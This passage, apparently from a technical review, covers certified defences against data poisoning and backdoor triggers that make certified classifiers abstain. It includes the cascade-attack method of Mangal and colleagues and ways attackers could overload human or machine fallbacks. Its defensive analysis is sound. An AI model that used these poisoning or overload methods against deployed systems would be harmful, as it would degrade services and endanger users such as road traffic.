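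The experiments used small problems. On Two-Moons, a toy dataset whose points form two interlocking half circles, certified accuracy was 75% with a radius of 0.001 for both the training data and the test input. On MNIST images of 1 and 7, it was 60% at a radius of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one of the 255 grey steps. These figures are for training from scratch. Certified accuracy was higher when training started from a network that had already learned from 100 trusted samples.

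FullCert's proof allows the attacker to change every pixel of every training image, but only very slightly, by at most 0.0001 on MNIST. A white square changes its pixels by 10,000 times that limit. The attacks with random labels also insert new samples, which the proof doesn't allow. The proof is better suited to faint, correctly labelled poison like that of Mehra and colleagues, although their changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST were still 1,000 times the limit.

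### Limiting how many samples the attacker controls

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also bounds the weights but considers an attacker who controls only some of the data. In its bounded model, the attacker can alter up to n samples and can change each input and label only by a limited amount. In its unbounded model, the attacker can add or remove any n samples. The unbounded model fits poisoning with random labels, because that attack adds a few hundred images with large triggers and arbitrary labels.

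Training usually processes the data in batches, and the method assumes that the attacker can poison up to n samples in each batch, not n in the whole dataset. For each weight, it finds the n samples in the batch whose poisoning could move that weight the furthest, and assumes that the attacker controls those. Different weights may have different worst samples, so the bounds include combinations of weight values that no real attack could achieve. For unbounded attacks, the defender also has to clip each sample's gradient to a maximum size, because otherwise one sample could move the weights without limit.

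The method takes less than twice as long as ordinary training when it uses simple interval bounds. But useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. The bounds are also looser with many classes than with two. On a toy dataset, five samples with altered labels widened the bounds about as much as 200 with slightly altered inputs, so attacks with random labels may be especially hard to certify against.

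Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with partition aggregation on MNIST with altered labels. Partition aggregation used an ensemble of 3,000 models and was never worse. The advantage of bounding the weights is that the defender trains and runs only one model.

They also applied the method to larger tasks by retraining only a network's final layers. In one, a network separated normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, and the attacker could tamper with new scans showing drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. With 600 altered labels in each batch of 6,000 scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level the network had reached before it saw the new scans. A trigger that could change each pixel by 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50% even when the training data was clean. In another task, they retrained a network that steers a car and bounded its error when up to 300 steering labels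 were slightly altered.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to privacy and to removing individual samples from a trained model. They also replace the simple ranges with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices exactly and gives tighter bounds on the weights. They note that a defender could combine their method with partition aggregation. This could help because each model in the ensemble would need a smaller guarantee, but someone would have to test whether the bounds stay tight on such small subsets of the data.

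### Stating the missing guarantee

When Lorenz and colleagues published their attacks, they pointed out that earlier poisoning defences protected accuracy rather than certification. Most poisoning certificates have the same limitation. Suppose a clean model gives an image a score of 3.0 for "3" and 1.0 for "8". A proof shows that no allowed poison could lower the first score below 2.0 or raise the second above 1.8, so the label is safe. Suppose also that the run-time certifier must allow for each score moving by 0.5 when the pixels change. On the clean model, it compares 2.5 with 1.5 and issues a certificate. In the worst case the proof allows, it compares 1.5 with 2.3 and abstains.

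A guarantee about abstention has to cover the certifier as well as the model. Let 𝒟 be the set of datasets the attacker could produce, 𝒯 the set of allowed triggers, including no trigger, and f_D′ the model trained on dataset D′. The worst-case abstention rate is

A = max over D′ in 𝒟 and t in 𝒯 of Pr(certification of f_D′ fails on t(x))

where x is a random live input and t(x) is the same input with the trigger. The certifier, its radius and its time limit are fixed in advance. A defender would want to prove that A is no larger than some number α, such as 20%.

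A classifier that rarely abstains can still certify wrong predictions, so the defender should count these errors as failures along with abstentions. The maximum failure rate is then one minus the lowest certified accuracy that any allowed dataset and trigger could cause.

In this formula, the attacker must use the same dataset and trigger for all inputs. Proving the limit for each input separately lets the attacker choose a new dataset and trigger each time, so the result can overestimate the damage, but it is still a valid upper bound.

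### Getting an abstention bound from existing proofs

FullCert can already provide such a bound for very small triggers, although Lorenz and colleagues do not state it. Suppose the run-time certifier uses radius ε, the trigger changes each pixel by at most ε, and the defender runs FullCert with a run-time radius of 2ε. If FullCert certifies a test input, every allowed model is robust within ε of every triggered version of that input. As with doubling the training radius against degradation attacks, a complete certifier with enough time, or one based on intervals, would then certify all of these versions at ε.

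The combined rate of abstentions and certified errors on the test set is therefore at most the share of inputs that FullCert fails to certify correctly. On MNIST 1 and 7, a certified accuracy of 60% gives a bound of 40% when the run-time radius and the trigger are each 0.00005. No practical trigger is that small, but the bound does limit how often poisoned training data can make the classifier abstain.

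The framework of Sosnin and colleagues allows a more direct proof. They proved that if a range of weights contains every model the attacker could cause training to produce, the attacker's success on any measure is at most the largest value of that measure within the range. The measure could be the share of triggered inputs on which certification fails, but they published bounds only on accuracy and prediction error.

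An ensemble like PECAN offers another way. Suppose the system has k models, answers only when it can withstand r insertions, and faces an attacker who makes r insertions and adds a trigger of size s. Let M be the number of models that certify the correct label of a clean input at radius 2s. After the attack, at least M − r of them still certify it at radius s. Even if all the others count against the winner, the system will answer as long as

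2M ≥ k + 4r + 1

With 1,200 models and 100 insertions, M must be at least 801. The share of test inputs for which M is lower is an upper limit on the share that end in abstentions or wrong answers. This limit could be high, since each model learns from only about 50 digits and has to certify at double the radius. Nobody appears to have measured it.

In all these cases, the defender should compute the bound before deployment and not require the stricter proof for each live answer. The malware results for PECAN show how many answers an additional proof can block. The defender also needs a trusted dataset as a starting point. A bound calculated around data that is already poisoned still covers the clean dataset if the clean dataset is within the allowed distance. But the attacker may already have reduced the margins, so the bound may be too high to be useful.

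These proofs all assume that the defender knows the training procedure, so none of them covers a direct attack. A supplier who adds a loss term or picks the weights by hand can produce a model outside the calculated range.

### Certifying a finished model against one shared trigger

Once the model is trained, its weights are known and only the trigger is uncertain. For this case, *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the damage an attacker can do by adding the same change to every input. The proof needs no information about how the supplier trained the model, so it could also apply to direct attacks.

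An ordinary certifier overestimates the possible errors here because it allows a different change for each input. Suppose the model misclassifies one digit only if a corner pixel gets brighter and another digit only if the same pixel gets darker. An ordinary certifier rejects both, but a single change applied to both digits can make the model misclassify only one of them.

Zeng and colleagues first use linear bounds like CROWN's. For each test input i and each wrong class j, they find a vector a and a number b such that the correct class's lead is at least

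aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ

for any shared change δ within the allowed size. A mixed-integer program then searches for the δ that leaves the fewest inputs with a positive lead over every wrong class. The number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of inputs and classes but not on the size of the network, which keeps the search manageable.

The improvement was moderate. On one small digit network, the share certified at 8/255 rose from 40.7% with the ordinary method to 52.0% with the method that assumes a shared change. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, it rose from 28.7% to 33.0% at 3/255. Each test used 100 images. On the largest digit network, neither method certified any images at 8/255 because the linear bounds were too loose. Zeng and colleagues also proved that a result from a sample can be extended to all inputs. From a sample of 1,000 digits, they concluded with 90% confidence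 that at least 84.7% of all digits would keep their correct label under any shared change within a radius of 6/255.

These figures are about labels, but a small change could make the method bound abstention. The defender would compute the linear bounds over a radius large enough for both the trigger and the run-time radius ε. A further change of up to ε per pixel can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of aᵢⱼ's entries. The program would subtract this amount from bᵢⱼ and search for the worst trigger as before. Every input that still had a positive lead would be robust at radius ε with the trigger added, so a complete certifier could certify it. This follows from the linear bounds, but there seems to be no published implementation.

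The method would still miss the white square. Zeng and colleagues tested a conventional backdoor with a patch that changes pixels by the full range from black to white. At the radii they could certify, the backdoored networks looked no different from clean ones. With a faint trigger of 5/255, the certified share was noticeably lower than a clean model's, even at radii smaller than the trigger. In a separate test with adversarially trained networks, they could identify a backdoor's target class by its unusually high certified share, but this would not work for random labels, which have no target class.

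Training can make these proofs easier. Xu and Singh report 35.62% certified accuracy against universal perturbations for their method, compared with 1.51% for the best earlier training methods of this type. The proofs would still not cover triggers such as an object in the scene, however large the certified radius. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* also points out that some small changes should alter the prediction. For example, adding a horizontal line at the top of a "1" can turn it into a "7".

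A defender could adapt the proof to patches by letting 16 pixels take any value and keeping the rest fixed. This would take 625 searches, one for each possible position of a 4 × 4 patch on a digit image. The bounds might be too loose, because each of the 16 pixels could vary over its whole range. If they were tight enough, most positions near the edge should pass, since changing a few background pixels rarely matters to an unattacked model. If only one corner failed, the defender would have a specific place to look for a trigger.

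## Planning the fallback for a full load

No filter, repair or proof described so far reliably stops a trigger like the white square, so a defender should plan for a successful attack. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can force its use repeatedly.

### How an attack changes quality and cost

Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect of abstention with two formulas, in which a is the abstention rate. A fallback that always gives an answer, such as a simpler model, lowers the average quality of the system's answers:

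total utility = (1 − a) × utility of the model + a × utility of the fallback

A fallback that gives good answers slowly, such as a person, raises the average cost in time or money:

total cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

The full cost of the model always counts, because the model runs on every request, including those on which it abstains.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and its model abstains as often as the poisoned digit model with bound-based training, on 2.8% of clean inputs and 66.2% of triggered ones. Without triggers, people review 28,000 requests a day. If 10% of requests carry the trigger, that number rises to 91,400, of which 66,200 are triggered. With 5 milliseconds per prediction and 5 seconds per review, the mean time per request rises from 0.145 to 0.462 seconds.

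The table shows how many reviewers the service would need if each worked an eight-hour shift without breaks. The last column shows how many machines it would need if the fallback were instead a slower certifier that took 100 seconds per input.

| Situation | Abstentions per day | Reviewers | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triggers | 28,000 | 5 | 33 |
| 10% of requests triggered | 91,400 | 16 | 106 |
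| All requests triggered | 662,000 | 115 | 767 |
| Model abstains on everything | 1,000,000 | 174 | 1,158 |

The last row is a realistic worst case because the classifier certified no triggered digits at ε = 0.05 under the direct attack with four loss terms.

Planners can't tell from the average cost when the queue will start to grow. Each additional 1% of traffic that carries the trigger adds about 6,340 reviews a day. A team that can do 50,000 reviews a day has almost twice the capacity it normally needs, but it falls behind once 3.5% of requests carry the trigger. The backlog then grows until the attack stops or somebody adds staff.

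The utility formula can also overestimate accuracy, because poisoning may make the model's own answers worse. Suppose the model is normally right on 99% of the inputs it answers and a simpler fallback model is right on 80%. For triggered inputs, the formula gives 0.338 × 99% + 0.662 × 80%, or about 86%. But the poisoned bound-based models classified only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly on average. If that holds at this radius, the system would be right on at most 62% of triggered inputs.

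At least 25,000 of the day's 100,000 triggered requests would then receive certified wrong answers, which never reach the fallback. The operator could have people check a random 1% of certified answers. This would add about 9,000 reviews a day and include about 250 of these errors, which should be enough to reveal the problem.

### What an attacker gains from each fallback

An attacker who can force abstentions can choose which of two models handles an input. If the simpler fallback model is easier to fool, forcing an abstention makes it easier to cause a wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues assume that the simpler model is more robust but less accurate, in which case the attacker gains only some extra mistakes. The defender should still train the simpler model on separate data, because the same poison could affect both models.

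An attacker can learn a fixed fallback answer in advance. Suppose an app store labels an app "harmless" whenever its malware classifier abstains on it. The attacker can then add the trigger to malware and publish it. If the fixed answer is "malware", the attacker can block honest developers by putting the trigger in a software library they use.

Refusing to act causes less harm if each user controls their own input. An attacker who adds a trigger to their own login photo, for example, locks only themselves out. But anyone can put a sticker on a traffic sign, and a car that stops whenever it can't certify a sign would stop wherever an attacker placed one.

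A slower, more precise certifier helps only if the model's predictions are robust. It would do little against random labels, which make most predictions on triggered digits wrong. But it might recover many answers after the direct attack with four loss terms, which leaves nearly all of those predictions correct. Nobody appears to have tested this. The operator should also set a daily limit on computing time, or the attacker could keep hundreds of machines busy.

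A person can usually recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, but people are the scarcest resource. In the traffic-sign scenario of Lorenz and colleagues, each car has its own driver, so a thousand affected cars don't overload anyone. The danger is that some drivers react too slowly. App store reviewers are easier to overload because all developers share them.

Attackers' inputs already reach human reviewers in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or only about 2%, most of which used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. These attackers were trying to evade detection rather than overload the analysts.

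### Why a chain of certified models can lose the guarantee

An operator might use a second certified model as the fallback: if model A has no certificate for its prediction, the system asks model B and returns B's prediction if that has one. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that such a cascade can break the guarantee even if both certifiers are correct. Their counterexample needs only two inputs, x and x′, within ε of each other. Applied to traffic signs, it looks like this:

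| | Input x | Input x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "give way", no certificate | "give way", certified |
| Model B | "stop", certified | "stop", no certificate |
| Cascade | "stop", certified | "give way", certified |

Each model gives the same prediction for both inputs, so neither certificate is wrong. The cascade changes its answer because the small change to the input switches which model it uses.

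Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such changes. It reduces the margins of the earlier models until they lose their certificates, while pushing a later model towards a different answer. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33% at ε = 0.1, but it classified only 11.17% of test images correctly under attack. The best single model in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%, so adding the other models made the system much less secure.

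The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 64.87%, but its accuracy fell to 58.15% under attack. The accuracy under attack was still above the best single model's certified accuracy of 52.65%, though a stronger attack might have reduced it further. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) bounds a cascade's error under attack over the whole data distribution, which limits the average damage but doesn't certify individual answers.

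Sending model A's prediction to a slower certifier is safe, because the prediction still comes from the same model. An operator can also use model B's answer without presenting it as certified by the whole system.

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a third option. The class with the most votes wins, whether or not those votes have certificates, and the system certifies it only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any other class

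Suppose three models with equal votes are trained on separate datasets, and an attacker poisons one dataset. If the trigger removes the certificate of the model trained on it but the other two models certify the same class, the system still answers, because two votes outnumber one. If the trigger affects two models, the system abstains. All three models run on every request, which triples the normal computation, but an attacker can't increase it further. However, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy on realistic datasets by voting, so the operator should check that the vote doesn't abstain too often on clean inputs.

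### Preparing for a surge

A human fallback can quickly become overloaded even without an attacker, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

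*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. These requests for help didn't come from a certifier, but a trigger on many signs at once could create a similar queue.

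Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works if cars need help at different times, but not if a shared cause makes half the fleet need help at once. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this staffing is enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions, but none disclosed how often its cars need help.

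Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed without human help. A certified classifier's operator could similarly reduce abstentions by accepting a smaller certified radius or skipping certification. But doing this during an attack would weaken the protection while somebody was tampering with inputs.

Limiting the number of reviews each account can cause makes the system harder to overload. In the example with a million requests, the attack adds 63,400 reviews a day, so with a limit of 20 reviews per account, the attacker would need at least 3,170 accounts. This helps if accounts are hard to create, but not if the trigger is in a popular library, because the extra reviews then come from thousands of honest developers. In that case, reviewers could group apps by shared code and inspect the library once, although they would still have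 to check the rest of each app.

Priority queues protect urgent or ordinary requests from the surge. Suppose the team can review 50,000 inputs a day and one day's abstentions include 25,200 clean inputs and 66,200 triggered ones. If reviewers pick inputs at random, they reach only 55% of each group. If monitoring of abstained inputs has revealed the trigger, they can review all the clean inputs first and still reach 37% of the triggered ones. They can't discard the remaining triggered inputs, because some may come from honest users or contain malware.

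Priorities must also account for how cases affect one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some stalled robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, so workers might have to free particular cars first. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage system. There are no published figures on how well it works under a similar load.

A load test would show whether these measures are enough. The operator could replay recorded traffic and make the certifier report failure on 10%, 50% and finally 100% of inputs. The test should include bursts of similar requests, and it should measure waiting times and how many decisions are correct, since tired reviewers may make more mistakes. No one appears to have published such a test for a certified classifier. After the power cut, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called for regulators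 to require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports.

Few companies will keep 174 reviewers on duty when they normally need five. A proven limit on the abstention rate would reduce that number. With a limit of 40%, for example, the operator would need 70. Without a proven limit, the operator needs a last resort that costs no more as the queue grows, and a rule for when to use it. An app store could temporarily stop publishing updates, though urgent security fixes would need another route. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. Starting such a shutdown before the queue gets long should leave fewer cars stranded in traffic.

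### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

The EU AI Act's main provision on these problems is Article 15, which applies to AI systems the law classifies as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Technical measures must, "where appropriate", address data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components.

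Forced abstention probably counts as altering a system's performance, but Article 15 doesn't specify how much work a fallback must handle. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, describes fail-safe plans as ways to interrupt operation safely when something abnormal happens (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Such a plan could prevent an accident while still giving an attacker the outage they wanted. Paragraph 5 covers only attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it would not apply to a lender that deliberately made its own model abstain on certain applicants.

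The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

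Article 15 may not apply directly to either of Lorenz and colleagues' scenarios. Motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I. According to an online commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the AI Act applies to products in that section only to a limited extent, and sector-specific rules set the detailed requirements. App-store malware screening is not clearly among the uses in Annex III.

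In the NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system. This definition fits forced abstention well, but they list backdoor poisoning under integrity because they assume that the trigger causes a wrong prediction. They also note that operators can usually detect availability poisoning through standard performance metrics, but those metrics would miss the backdoors of Lorenz and colleagues, which barely affect accuracy on clean inputs. A company that uses the taxonomy as a checklist should therefore add tests for triggers that cause abstention.
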